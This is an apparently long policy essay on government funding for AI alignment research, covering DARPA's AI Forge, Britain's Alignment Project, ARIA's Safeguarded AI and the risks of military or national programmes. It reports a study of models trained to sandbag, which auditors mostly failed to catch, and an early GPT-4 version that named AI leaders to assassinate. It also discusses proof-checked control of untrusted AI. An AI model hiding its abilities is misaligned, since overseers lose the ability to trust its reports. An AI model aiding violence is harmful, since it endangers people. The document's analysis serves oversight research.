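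Revising the list twice a year keeps it up to date in a fast-moving field, but each project lasts a year. By the time a team demonstrates its results, DARPA will have published at least one new list and may have lost interest in the problem. A doctorate takes about five years, so a university can't safely take on a student with a single AI Forge award. Losing teams can try again, and winners presumably can too, so a team could win several awards in a row but can't rely on doing so.

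### Britain's Alignment Project

The British government has funded alignment more directly. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has grown from £15 million to more than £27 million since July 2025. Its first partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the charity Schmidt Sciences. Microsoft and others joined later. Early in 2026, the institute announced 60 projects in eight countries, and it planned a second round for that summer.

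Applicants did not have to be British or show that their work had a military use. The average grant is less than half of what an AI Forge project could get in the first cycle, but there are more grants, and they cover theory that would be hard to demonstrate to a council within 12 months. For example, the institute is interested in debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Mathematicians try to prove when honesty is the debaters' best strategy, even if the judge can follow only a small part of the argument. Such a proof would be valuable for supervising systems that know more than people do, but it would depend on assumptions about the debaters and the judge that might not hold in practice.

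It is too early for the 60 projects to have produced much. The institute's own researchers have published more, including one of the best available tests of whether people can detect a model that is hiding its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, training some of them to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team had to identify which ones.

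The second team could not reliably tell which models were hiding an ability. Some models imitated a weaker model so well that their answers did not reveal the difference. Examining the models' internal workings looked promising at first but also proved unreliable. A little extra training on a single correct example of the task brought out the hidden ability every time. But it sometimes also improved models that were hiding nothing, so a tester who relied on it would wrongly flag some of them.

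A DARPA manager could set almost exactly this test for an alignment programme, and in 2025 a capable team with full access to the models failed it. The models were also far less capable than the ones Hubinger worries about, and they had not chosen to hide anything. But the researchers learned within one project which methods were weak, and funders should have that kind of knowledge before they spend heavily.

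### Safeguarded AI changes its plan

ARIA's £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. It originally aimed to get useful work out of a powerful AI system without trusting it. For an electricity grid, for example, experts would first write, with help from AI, a mathematical model of the grid and a precise safety requirement, such as a maximum probability of a blackout. The untrusted AI system would then design a controller for the grid and prove that it met the requirement. A much simpler program would check the proof. The new controller would be used only if the proof was correct, and a safe backup would take over if the grid began to behave in ways the model did not cover.

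Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so a simple program can check the work of a very capable AI system. The system could have any aims, as long as it had to pass this check, because a false proof would fail regardless. The approach therefore doesn't rely on tests that a model might recognise.

The weak point is the mathematical model. A proof shows that the controller is safe for the grid as modeled, but the real grid may differ. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that nobody can describe most of the physical world accurately enough for strong guarantees, especially where people or living things are involved. His argument applies well to a general-purpose agent that talks to customers or does biological research. Formal verification is much more plausible for a grid, because engineers have used models of grids for a century.

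ARIA had planned to give one organisation £18 million to develop the specialised AI for this. It dropped that plan in late 2025 because the frontier companies' general models were improving so fast that a separate effort seemed unnecessary. It put more emphasis on the mathematical tools for writing models and checking proofs, and on using those tools for ordinary engineering and software security.

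The change is to ARIA's credit, since Cohen and Noll found that governments usually keep funding such projects long after the reason for them has gone. It also shows how quickly a plan for AI research goes out of date. The programme's clearest products so far are mathematical papers and prototype tools, such as CatColab, a free program for building formal models together. Nobody has yet used a chain of proofs like the one in the original plan to run an important real system.

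### NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program in 2023 with an expected $20 million, partly from Open Philanthropy. The first awards totaled $10.9 million, and NSF called for more proposals in 2024. Many of the teams studied how to keep machines that learn, such as drones and parts of the power grid, safe in conditions unlike their training. This is mostly reliability research, though language models also have to handle situations their developers didn't foresee.

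The most interesting part of the programme was NSF's rule against funding research that would make a system safer mainly by making it better at its normal task. A more accurate image classifier is safer, for instance, but companies will pay for that improvement anyway. The rule gives reviewers a practical way to exclude product research relabelled as safety work, and a levy or spending requirement for AI companies would need a similar one. Applying it takes judgement. Training on human ratings, for example, would have been hard to classify when it was new.

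### What developers and the military took up

These programmes have produced many papers and a fair amount of free software, some of which other people use. GARD's tools went to the Pentagon, and developers outside the programme use IBM's library. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, a free program for testing AI models, has spread further, to other governments, independent testers and some of the frontier companies. All of these are testing tools, which people can adopt without changing how they build anything and which save them work from the first day.

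It is hard to find a frontier company that trains its models differently because of a government programme. Companies and charity-funded researchers contributed most to the field's two most influential ideas, training on human ratings and the close study of a language model's internal workings. Government money may have helped in ways that are hard to trace, by training students who later joined those companies. But the record does not support the claim that DARPA has already shown it can improve alignment in the models people use.

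It also doesn't show that DARPA can't, because the agency had hardly tried until 2026, apart from AICRAFT and the special case of In the Moment. Most of its earlier safety programmes started before large language models were in wide use. Their teams worked on image classifiers and vehicles, and methods for those often don't carry over to language models, so it would be unfair to blame Explainable AI for not solving chatbot alignment.

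AI Forge is the first real test, and DARPA could make it more informative than most of its programmes. Some finalists at each Pitch Day will narrowly miss out. If DARPA kept the scores, researchers could later compare these finalists with the narrow winners, as Howell and her colleagues did with Air Force contracts. The comparison would be rough with 26 projects, and it would have to measure more than papers. It could record how many frontier developers tried a method, whether they kept it, and whether it revealed faults in their next model.

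If the first teams start early in 2027, they will demonstrate their results early in 2028. Congress is due to settle the fiscal 2028 budget by October 2027, so it will have to decide whether to expand the programme before seeing those results.

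## What harm could a large or military programme do?

If Congress expands AI Forge before anyone has seen results, the obvious risk is wasted money. Some critics think a large programme, especially a military one, could leave people in more danger from AI than if the government had spent nothing.

### Can safety research make AI more dangerous?

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) want governments to fund alignment but take seriously the possibility that this could do harm. A project can speed up work on making AI safe, work on making it powerful, or both. If it helps safety a little and capability a lot, people may end up worse off.

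Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings and was used to build the first ChatGPT, is an example of how this can happen. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. They hoped it would let people give AI systems goals that nobody can write down. Others later used it to produce better summaries and to make models refuse harmful requests. But it also made chatbots good enough to sell, and after ChatGPT came out, Google's parent company reportedly declared a "code red" and put far more effort into AI products.

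Nobody can say whether the method did more harm than good. Companies could already get some of the same effect by training chatbots on sample answers written by people, so a popular chatbot would probably have appeared before long without it.

Research into how models work, known as interpretability, can also make AI more powerful by accident. One team that found a way for models to handle much longer texts wrote that its work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidents matter much overall, because so many people are already trying to make AI more powerful on purpose.

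Guest and colleagues also worry that researchers will describe capability work as safety research to win grants. Researchers can do this without lying, because the same project often helps both capabilities and safety, and experts disagree about which it helps more. When the US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, many chemists started calling their existing work nanotechnology. Guest and colleagues expect the problem to be worst where a funder gives out large sums under a vague definition of safety, and cite loosely sketched plans for a "Manhattan project for AI safety" as an example.

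Private investors have already put a lot of money into work that fits both descriptions. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, says its only product will be "a safe superintelligence". It plans to make AI more capable while keeping safety ahead. The company has raised about $8 billion, according to *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026). That is more than 40 times the $185 million of public and charitable funding counted earlier. A grant panel would find it very hard to decide how much of the company's work was safety research.

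Guest and colleagues recommend that applicants explain why their project would reduce risk rather than just improve AI, and that outside experts look for flaws in the explanation. Funders should start with the projects that reduce risk most relative to how much more useful they make AI. NSF's rule for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is similar. But a funder that picks the best projects first will run out of them as its budget grows, and will then have to pay for work that does more to make AI useful. A $5 billion programme would therefore probably speed up AI more per dollar than a $50 million one.

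### Could it turn into a race?

Critics of the Manhattan Project comparison fear that a national programme would race to build artificial general intelligence, as the congressional commission on China has recommended. A programme that started with alignment could end up doing the same. The government might train some of the most dangerous models itself to study them, as Hammond suggests. The armed forces would then want to use them, and officials would worry about falling behind China.

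The Manhattan Project outlived its original purpose. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined because he feared a German bomb, and left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building one. Hardly any of his colleagues followed him. In October 1949 the scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller and others campaigned for it, and President Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months later.

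Glickman, Kak and Myers West, writing for the AI Now Institute, a critic of the big technology companies, argue that arms-race talk makes any restraint on those companies look unpatriotic, "like blocking the Apollo program". If they are right, advocates of alignment research take a risk when they borrow names like Apollo, because a politician who has voted for a new Apollo may find it hard to vote to slow it down.

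Others think a single state project could calm a race already under way. A company that discovers its models are dangerous can stop work, but it can't stop its rivals. In an online discussion among AI safety researchers, one supporter of a national project argued that the government could make everyone pause, negotiate with other countries and guard the models better against theft. Another participant doubted that the US government would set up one central laboratory. He thought a project meant to beat China would more likely subsidise many companies, and would then be very hard to stop.

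Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this argument in the most detail. A single project would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Regulators could slow the companies without merging them, and rivalry also has some benefits, since each company wants to look more responsible than its rivals and will look for faults in their systems.

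A large programme could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and extends its lead to 18 by pooling all its chips. It could then spend six more months on safety before releasing a dangerous system. But China might pool its own chips in response and cut the lead to nine months. An American government that had justified the project to voters as a way to beat China would also find it harder to stop at the critical moment, even if it was well ahead.

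Forethought thinks merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, but stresses that it is very unsure. It worries most about concentrated power. If only one organisation had the strongest models, few outsiders would have the skill or access to notice if someone had trained those models to be secretly loyal to a particular person or group.

Barnett and Scher reject a national project more firmly in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which rates four possible futures on four dangers. They work at MIRI, which now spends most of its effort on policy.

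| Future | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are judgements, and someone less worried about losing control of AI would rate several of them differently. Barnett and Scher don't expect moving today's companies into a national project to reduce the risk of losing control. They expect it to reduce only misuse, mainly because fewer people would have the models.

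The objection that a government programme could start an arms race is convincing against a laboratory that trains the most powerful models, but much weaker against research grants. AI Forge pays universities to study models that already exist, so it could contribute to a race only very indirectly. The danger would grow if Congress put alignment grants and the development of more powerful models under the same director, who would probably cut the grants first when model development ran late.

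### Whose orders should it follow?

Early in 2026, AE Studio posted on a forum for AI safety researchers, inviting applications to AICRAFT, its exploratory project for DARPA. One reader, strongly opposed to war, replied that the invitation had no place there. The reader called an army about the worst user an AI system could have, and compared the invitation to an oil company recruiting for greener drilling at an environmental conference. The reader also argued that aligning AI with the military would not be enough, and that AI should have firm principles of its own, such as peace and respect for the law.

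The AICRAFT team answered that the project was basic research, category 6.1 in the Pentagon's system, and compared it to NSF grants. An objection to such work would apply to all basic research on alignment. Another reply was that the Pentagon would build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers helped, so a boycott would only make those systems less safe, and that the idea of AI with peaceful values was a wish with no technical method behind it.

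Better alignment helps whoever the system is aligned with (its "principal"), even if that person wants to do harm. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem". They describe a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When a tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model tried to help by naming leaders of the field to assassinate.

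For AI Forge, DARPA wants AI models that follow "operator intent", including in missions where they act faster than people can normally supervise. A system trained only to follow its operator would carry out a plainly unlawful order, which a soldier is supposed to refuse. DARPA also wants models that stop and ask when the stakes are high, which would help in some of these cases, but not if the operator tells them to continue.

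Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) dispute the claim that basic research is separate from war. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, they collected 7,187 documents from Pentagon calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023. One 2024 fellowship offers money for "blue sky" research but requires it to be relevant to long-term national security and to train students for defence work. An Army call for basic research on laser sensing mentions aiming artillery. Widder and colleagues conclude that the label "basic research" mainly lets researchers avoid thinking about how the military might use their work.

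The examples Widder and colleagues give show that a 6.1 label describes how far a project is from use, but gives little indication of what the funder hopes to use it for. The AICRAFT team's first answer is therefore weaker than it looks. But Widder and colleagues chose their examples by reading and did not count how common such language is. They also studied what the Pentagon asked for, not what researchers then did. Military funding can also produce technology used mostly by civilians, as it did when DARPA paid for the ARPANET.

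The argument that a boycott would achieve nothing is stronger for some research subjects than for others. A method for finding hidden triggers protects anyone who uses AI, and the Pentagon will probably buy AI even without one. A method for making drones follow targeting orders more exactly has few other uses. A researcher could reasonably take DARPA's money for the first and refuse it for the second.

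### Who gets to read the results?

In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way to send coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ kept the discovery secret until 1997. Three researchers at MIT found the same method independently in 1977 and published it, and it became one of the main ways to protect online payments. If the MIT researchers had also worked for GCHQ, the public might have waited much longer for secure online shopping.

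Secrecy would be particularly harmful in alignment, because Americans benefit if Chinese developers also make their models safe. A similar problem arose in nuclear security after the attacks of September 2001, when American officials considered giving Pakistan the coded locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The New York Times reported in 2007 that they decided against it for legal reasons. Pakistani officials had also suspected that American locks might contain a hidden off switch. Chinese developers would have similar doubts about an alignment method from a secret American laboratory, but they could check a published method themselves.

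DARPA's recent AI programmes are more open than this objection implies. CLARA, its programme on machine learning and logical proof, requires teams to release their software under a licence that lets companies use it, according to Granted AI, which helps people apply for grants. Open release is also expected in AI Forge. But how open the work is depends on each contract. One reader of the AICRAFT announcement asked who would own the code and what approvals researchers would need before publishing, which are sensible questions for any applicant.

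Keeping a result secret is sometimes right. In 1940 Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, misled by a faulty measurement of their own, turned to heavy water, which was much harder to get. An alignment finding that also showed how to build far more powerful models might deserve similar care. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing such findings only with people who work on safeguards, but concede that this would often be a mistake, since other scientists could not check the result or build on it.

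Citizenship rules limit who does the work as well as who reads it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Applicants at institutions outside the United States could not have led a project in AI Forge, which is for American universities. Citizenship rules are meant to keep out spies, but they don't always succeed. Theodore Hall, an American born in New York, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb while working at Los Alamos.

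### When one funder makes a mistake

If Congress gave a single agency $1 billion a year for AI safety and other funding from outside the AI companies stayed at $185 million, that agency would provide 84 per cent of the non-company total. Most researchers would have to work on what it wanted to fund. At $100 million a year, its share would be 35 per cent, and a scientist it rejected could more easily find money elsewhere.

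The history of natural language processing shows how much a large funder can change a field. The Pentagon used to fund researchers for years with few conditions, but in the 1980s DARPA began to make them compete on shared tests. Gururaja and other researchers found that this changed what people studied and how they worked. The competition brought steady, measurable progress, but also gave researchers a reason to drop ideas that didn't quickly improve a score. In alignment the harm could be greater, because a model may score well only because it has recognised the test.

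A dominant funder can also do great damage by withdrawing. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for Britain's main science funder. Public support then ended at all but a few British universities, and the field took about a decade to recover.

Politicians can redirect a programme without closing it. Wired reported that in March 2025 NIST sent the US AI Safety Institute's outside partners a new agreement, which dropped "AI safety" from the skills it wanted from them and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias" instead. That spring NSF cancelled more than 1,000 grants, many on misinformation or on widening access to science, because they no longer fitted the government's priorities.

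A programme can struggle for money even with strong support from the president. The White House compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but both chambers of Congress rejected its request for a $1.2 billion budget for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. A Senate draft would provide about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, calls it "a decade-long endeavor" and says a lack of funding is limiting its impact.

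Britain's funding plans have also been unreliable. AISI's *Our priority research areas* told researchers to expect a second round of the Alignment Project in summer 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that a similar programme is unlikely this year, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had turned down a job to apply in the summer would probably have had no second round to apply to.

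These are good reasons to spread public money among several agencies, but they don't show that alignment research would be better off without public money. The field already depends heavily on one private funder. FAR.AI's *Grant Program*, for example, runs on a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy. It accepts only researchers nominated by trusted experts, because it has too few people to judge open applications. A modest public programme would give researchers who don't know those experts somewhere else to apply.

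### Should governments slow AI down instead?

Some of the people who fear AI most think research is the wrong place to start. They argue that companies are making AI more powerful too quickly for alignment researchers ever to catch up. Barnett and Scher want governments to develop the ability to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, for example by monitoring advanced chips, and eventually to use that ability. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, has also called for more coordination between companies and governments, because competition makes it harder to put safety first.

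Alignment research without regulation can make things worse, according to Guest and colleagues. Suppose a company would earn $10 billion by releasing a new model, and its customers would gain another $10 billion. A disaster would cost the company $20 billion, which is all it is worth, and would cost society $500 billion in total. If the chance of disaster is 60 per cent, the company's expected loss is $12 billion, so it doesn't release the model. If alignment research cuts the chance to 10 per cent, the company's expected loss falls to $2 billion and it releases the model. Society's expected loss is then $50 billion, against a gain of $20 billion. The company profits from release if the chance of disaster is below 50 per cent, but society benefits only if it is below 4 per cent. Guest and colleagues call the range between the two the "dangerous valley", and suggest that regulators license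 the riskiest models to keep companies out of it.

Politicians may also pay for research to put off a harder decision. In 1980 Congress set up a ten-year research programme on acid rain that cost more than $500 million. For most of the decade, the Reagan administration argued that the country needed more research before making power stations cut their pollution. Congress required the cuts in 1990, before the programme had published its final report. The science was good, but it would have been more useful if the government had acted sooner on what researchers already knew.

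Yet slowing development helps far more if people use the extra time for research. Barnett and Scher accept that a halt is not a complete strategy, and they think the field might need decades of dedicated research before development could safely resume. The forum essay that compared alignment with steam engines and Apollo implies that 40,000 to 90,000 person-years of work remain. The 600 people who now do technical safety research full time would need 67 to 150 years to finish it, which is longer than any government is likely to maintain a halt. Ten times as many people would need 7 to 15 years, although these estimates are guesses and some research can't be sped up by adding people.

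Governments also need the researchers before a pause begins. Forethought expects safety work to be especially valuable in the period between AI that matches people and AI that far surpasses them. A pause at that point might last only months, which is too short to train thousands of researchers. Regulators would need research too, because they can't license a model without a test they trust.

A slowdown may not need to last long. Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic researchers, has said people will call alignment difficult if building powerful AI takes two years longer with it than without it, or 50% longer, whichever is less. By that standard, a two-year delay could be enough to solve a difficult problem, as long as researchers work on the right things during it. Congress could fund research and regulate at the same time, since the two need different committees and mostly different people.

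### Which safeguards would help?

| Safeguard | Harm it mainly reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Secrecy and distrust | Also spreads findings that make AI more powerful |
| Independent review | Relabelling and weak research | Few qualified reviewers |
| Several funders | Lock-in and sudden cuts | Each may leave the hard part to the others |
| Civilian control | Military aims | Civilian officials can race too |
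| Joint international laboratory | National rivalry and citizenship limits | Years of negotiation |

Open publication is the cheapest of these measures and the easiest to write into a grant. An agency could require it by default and have someone with no stake in the project justify each exception in writing.

Civilian control offers limited protection. When a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the US bomb programme from the Army in January 1947, the country had about a dozen nuclear weapons. By 1960 it had more than 18,000. The commission's scientific advisers could object to the hydrogen bomb but could not stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that Congress give a state AI project's board of technical experts binding powers, including the power to refuse permission to train a new model. Staff could also raise concerns anonymously through a representative. A grant programme needs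 fewer safeguards, but it should at least publish its reviewers' reasons.

Most proposals for an international laboratory involve countries building AI together. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the United States, its allies and the leading companies start with a pilot project, invest more if it goes well, and eventually do all their largest training runs in shared, heavily guarded facilities. Countries would join to get access to scarce AI chips. Belfield thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than projects run by one country or one company, but expects it to take years or decades. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty.

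An alliance of this kind could still race against China, and it would concentrate power much as a national project would. One commenter on Forethought's earlier paper suggested limiting the joint project to the first and most expensive stage of training. Private companies would then adapt the models and compete to sell them, so the project could not profit from them or use them for lobbying.

An international laboratory that worked only on alignment would avoid most of these problems. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and its convention bars work for military purposes and requires it to make its results public. Soviet scientists worked with it during the Cold War. Politics still affects CERN, which ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the war in Ukraine, but no single government can close it or change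 what it studies.

CERN's physicists needed a shared site because no European country could afford the largest accelerators alone. Alignment researchers mostly need computing power and access to the newest models, which a company can provide over the internet, so a shared fund could give them many of the same benefits. The Alignment Project is already such a fund, but Britain decides when to hold the next funding round. A treaty could give such a fund a fixed ten-year budget, with governments contributing in proportion to their national income, as CERN's members do.
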